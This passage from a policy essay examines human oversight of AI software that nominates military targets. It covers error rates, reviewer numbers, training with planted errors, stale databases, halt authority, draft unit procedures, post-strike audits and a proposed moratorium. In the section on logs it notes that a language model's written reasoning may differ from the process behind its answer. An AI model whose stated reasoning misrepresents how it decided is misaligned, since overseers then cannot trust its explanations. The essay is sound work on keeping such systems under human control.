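A headquarters can limit in advance what the software may nominate as a target, for example only launchers and tanks, in one valley, for six hours. This guards against using a model in conditions it was never tested for. ARI reports that Maven's first vision models were trained largely on images of Afghanistan and were of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until developers added images from there. A time limit also makes someone check the area again before extending it, because by then the road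 may be full of people fleeing. However, the software will miss lawful targets outside the limits. There is good reason to expect such limits to prevent errors, but no published figures show how many.

Commanders also need to know what share of the software's target nominations prove false in conditions like those they face, rather than the classifier's overall accuracy. The West Point cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested, which suggests that officers would use this information.

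Error rates go out of date whenever developers change the model or the weather changes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend evaluation teams at the major US commands, and these teams could keep the rates current. Testing delays useful updates, so it will meet resistance. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless the requirement is in law. The board could therefore waive a testing rule at one of its monthly meetings if the rule were only Pentagon policy.

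Training with planted errors would prepare reviewers for software that is usually right. Instructors would mix false nominations, such as a drilling rig labelled as a launcher or a clinic with a six-year-old database entry and no alert, into a realistic list, then show reviewers which errors they had missed. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag.

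The evidence for testing target reviewers with planted errors is indirect. Küsters and Conradie claim that structured training can reduce automation bias, and Raska wants officers to learn to question AI output, but neither tests planted errors. Twenty planted errors at 10 minutes each would add only 200 minutes to the 10,000 needed to review 1,000 nominations, or 2%. If the reviewers caught 16 of the 20, their true catch rate would probably be between 58% and 92%, an imprecise estimate but far better than none. Live operations would make the test more realistic, but exercises are safer because a software fault during operations could send a real missile to the planted clinic.

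### Fourteen reviewers and one database

The most direct way to protect reviewers' time is to cap nominations. By the earlier formula, the hypothetical cell of four reviewers on a 12-hour shift has under 3 minutes for each of its 1,000 nominations. To give each one 10 minutes, the headquarters can either use 14 reviewers or cut the list to 288. If meals, handovers and discussions leave only eight hours for review, the headquarters needs 21 reviewers or a list of 192.

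Fourteen reviewers are few compared with the number of staff that AI saves. Even if the 20-person cell that Probasco studied needed ten more reviewers, it would have only 30 people, compared with 2,000 in 2003. The Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour is much harder to reconcile with careful review. If each review took 10 minutes, 167 people would have to be reviewing at the same time.

Experiments on time pressure give only general support for a ceiling. The pathology experiment found modestly higher reliance on AI under time pressure, but nobody appears to have published a trial of a ceiling with targeting staff, and the 10-minute figure is an assumption. A ceiling also delays action on some lawful targets and lets others escape. Küsters and Conradie suggest a related rule, a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation. This rule is weaker on its own, because a reviewer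 with 40 files open can wait out the period on all of them at once without reading any.

Extra review time also doesn't help when every reviewer relies on the same faulty database. Suppose 100 of the 353 false nominations come from outdated entries, like the clinic still listed as a depot, and the other 253 contain mistakes a reviewer could see in the video. As before, reviewers catch 20% of the visible mistakes in 3 minutes and 80% in 10. In the last row, they also get recent images that reveal 80 of the 100 outdated entries.

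| Review arrangement | Visible mistakes that pass | Database errors that pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 reviewers, under 3 minutes each | 202 | 100 | 302 |
| 14 reviewers, 10 minutes each | 51 | 100 | 151 |
| 14 reviewers, 10 minutes each, with recent images | 51 | 20 | 71 |

The extra reviewers halve the number of errors but catch none of the database errors. Spending an hour on each nomination would not catch them either, and neither would adding a second reviewer who consulted the same database entry.

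### What reviewers should see, and in what order

A second source helps only if its errors are independent of the first source's errors. For a building, the second source could be last week's satellite image, live drone video or an aid organisation's list of clinics. An analyst's report based on the old database entry would add nothing.

This safeguard can slow the search for other targets, because a drone that is confirming one target is not searching for another. Cloud may also block the view, and useful information may be hard to reach. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two other military tasks, resupplying artillery and planning air sorties, and found that much of the necessary data sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site was similarly out of reach.

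Showing the source and age of the data takes much less time. The screen should give the date of the evidence rather than the date of the last edit, because otherwise an analyst who corrects the spelling in an old entry may make it look new. How old the evidence can be depends on the target. A bridge will probably still be a bridge after five years, but a building's use can change within months and a launcher can move within minutes.

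The Minab case is the best evidence for this measure, but officials reportedly ignored alerts about old data, which suggests that a warning may not be enough. An expired entry should therefore block the nomination until someone checks the site again and records the check. In a large campaign this could delay strikes on hundreds of lawful targets, so forces would do better to update their databases in peacetime.

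Reviewers can reduce the influence of the machine's label by recording their own judgement before they see it. The software would point to a location without naming the object, and the reviewer would write down what is there and who is nearby. The software would then show its label, and a second person would review any disagreement. A reviewer who had already written "lorry with a mast, people queuing" would find it harder to overlook the queue.

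The research on emergency medicine gives some support for having reviewers judge a target before they see the software's answer, because rushed people tended to stick with whichever answer came first. But reviewers can cling to their own mistakes too, and they may respond more slowly without early advice. A headquarters that doesn't have time to do this for all 1,000 nominations could do it for a random 100, which would also show how often its reviewers and the software agree.

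All this checking is useless if a reviewer who finds a problem cannot stop the strike. Anyone who sees the evidence should be able to halt a target nomination, and it should stay halted until a named person answers the objection. On the Vincennes, nobody had to answer the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make one person in the chain of command accountable for each attack on an AI-generated target, and that person could also be responsible for answering objections.

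A halt also has to work as the crew expects. ARI describes how, after the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but this automatically triggered an engagement and the Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft. Staff need to practise halting and restarting the system they will use.

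If reviewers can halt strikes, some targets will escape, because a nervous reviewer may stop a lawful strike on a launcher that then drives away. Commanders should count these losses too, but they should not punish a reviewer for an objection that was reasonable at the time, because the next reviewer will then keep quiet.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. This would catch errors that arise late, for example when a launcher moves beside a school. But reviewing each of 1,000 nominated targets three times, for 10 minutes each time, would require 42 reviewers, so a force would probably have to shorten its list.

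### Draft procedures for an Australian unit

The Cove offers five draft procedures that suit a commander who has to decide within 90 seconds. They are specific enough to try, and units could adapt them before their next exercise.

| Procedure | What staff do | Where it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one | The commander repeats the words without questioning them |
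| Bias flag | Staff tag a target if the training data is of unknown origin or from a partner, or the model has changed recently | The flag changes the records and later review but does not stop the strike |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve if expected civilian harm is high or a partner made the recommendation | A false estimate of harm keeps the strike below the threshold |
| Legal officer's script | The lawyer asks five set questions | The lawyer has no time for real answers |
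| After-action trigger | Staff record the model, score, checks and flags after an AI-derived strike, and a higher formation reviews the records together | Nobody acts on what the records show |

In the drilling rig case, the call-and-response would make the operator say aloud that the database entry was six years old, which might prompt the commander to ask for the video. Review by a second officer might not help, because a database that omits the clinic also produces a low estimate of civilian harm, so the strike would never reach that officer. Sending the second officer a small random sample of strikes with low harm estimates would reduce this weakness.

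The lawyer's first question is the best of the five. It asks whether the target is lawful based on the verification that staff hold "independent of the AI". If the only evidence is the software's label, the answer is no. But the scenario gives the lawyer 30 seconds, or six seconds per question. Staff would need to prepare the answers beforehand, and they may have none for a target that appeared a minute ago. The last question, about what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds, is useful mainly if the commander can allow the extra time.

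The Cove presents the procedures as examples for units to try out and reports no results. An exercise could easily test them by giving the same planted errors to two cells, only one of which uses the procedures.

### What to check after a strike

Logs help only if someone reads them. Entries that show patterns, such as staff finding more false nominations after a model update, are the most useful to a headquarters that wants to improve rather than assign blame. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the AI's reasoning in readable form. This needs care with language models, because their written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer. Detailed logs also require storage and staff, and an enemy who captured or stole one would learn a lot about how a force chooses its targets.

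Strike assessment should show whether the target was labeled correctly. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that AI can undermine this step if information about an attack's effects passes through the same data systems that informed the decision. If software labels the wreckage of the drilling rig as a destroyed launcher, staff will count the strike as a success. Developers may then train the next model on that image, making the error harder to find.

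Assessment therefore needs evidence from outside the targeting system, such as hospital records, local witnesses or an analyst who does not know the original label. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, acknowledge that these checks use up some of the time AI saves, which tempts a busy force to skip them. They offer reasoning but no measurements. Even so, there is little reason to trust a classifier to assess the wreckage of a lorry it misidentified when intact.

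An audit can find errors that nobody has reported. An independent team might take 50 of the 1,000 nominations at random, including some that reviewers rejected, and spend an hour checking each against every available source. Those 50 hours would give a commander a rough error rate for both the software and the reviewers. The audit would need the kind of staff that the Pentagon cut from its civilian-harm teams before the Minab strike.

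### Should armies stop until these conditions exist?

Campaigners doubt that armed forces will adopt such measures while they keep using the software. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on AI as "the basis for targeting decisions". States would lift it once the data were reliable and lawfully gathered, users could mentally handle the pace and number of decisions, and people deliberated before using force. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

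Human Rights Watch argues that armies are fielding this software faster than anyone can test it, so it is being tested in combat. Withdrawing a faulty system after it has killed people is too late. A moratorium would also reverse the incentives by requiring extra reviewers to be in place before a general gets the long target list. At present, the general gets the list immediately and can postpone adding the reviewers.

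The Pentagon usually answers that people already make the decisions. Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). This does not address Human Rights Watch's concern about decisions that a human formally approves but that are automatic in practice.

Armed forces have better arguments against a moratorium. Human analysts make mistakes too, and a moratorium could take away software that catches errors. It would also constrain only the states that obeyed it. Küsters and Conradie, who want much stricter oversight, accept that the drawbacks of limiting only one side would outweigh the benefits, and they call for commitments that other states can verify. Verification would be difficult because an inspector can count missile launchers but cannot easily find out whether software helped to write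 a target list.

Current neural networks may be unable to meet the explainability condition, in which case the moratorium would have no foreseeable end. Human Rights Watch could reply that a force should not attack a building unless it can explain why it is doing so. That reply is persuasive when the software's label is the only evidence, but much less so when a reviewer has confirmed the target from live video.

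A narrower pause seems easier to defend. A force could stop using AI nominations of buildings and people for planned strikes until it had tested the system's error rates and had enough reviewers and an independent source for each target. It could keep using AI for missile defence and for finding mistakes in its own lists. It would lose speed mainly where it has time to spare. Commanders would object that the pause could delay first-day strikes that can destroy an enemy's air defences before they fire. That is a real drawback, but such sites are often known years ahead, so staff can verify them before the war starts.

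Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the question was how fast to "run with scissors". He thinks the Pentagon has chosen to move very fast.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

Outsiders can rarely watch a review, but a headquarters, an inspector or a parliamentary committee with access to the logs could look for signs that reviewers are approving nominations without checking them. The best-known sign is a rejection rate near zero, but it means little until someone has measured the software's error rate. If tests show that 35% of nominations are false and reviewers reject 20 out of 1,000, then 330 false ones have passed even if every rejection was right. If only 1% are false, a careful team would reject about ten, so 20 rejections would not be worrying.

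Differences in rejection rates between reviewers can also reveal problems. If the headquarters assigns nominations at random and one reviewer rejects 30% while three others reject 1%, either the first is far too strict or the other three are barely checking.

| Sign in the records | Possible innocent explanation | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers approve before the video could have loaded | Someone reviewed the target earlier that day | A record of the earlier review |
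| Time per nomination falls whenever the list grows | The added targets are easier to judge | A slow second review of a random sample |
| Nobody has halted a strike for months | Staff catch errors at an earlier stage | Records of those earlier rejections |
| Reviewers give the same reason for every approval | The targets are all alike | The reviewers' own descriptions of what they saw |
| Estimates of civilian harm sit just below the limit for higher approval | Planners chose smaller weapons to reduce the harm | The estimates made before those changes |

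Commanders who know that inspectors track rejection rates and review times can improve those figures without improving the reviews. Staff would meet a quota of rejections by dropping a few lawful targets, and a minimum review time by leaving files open while they did something else. Tests with planted errors, such as a clinic listed as a military target, are harder to cheat, provided the reviewers cannot recognise the planted files. A review team that approves most of the planted clinics is approving targets without checking them, whatever its rejection rate.
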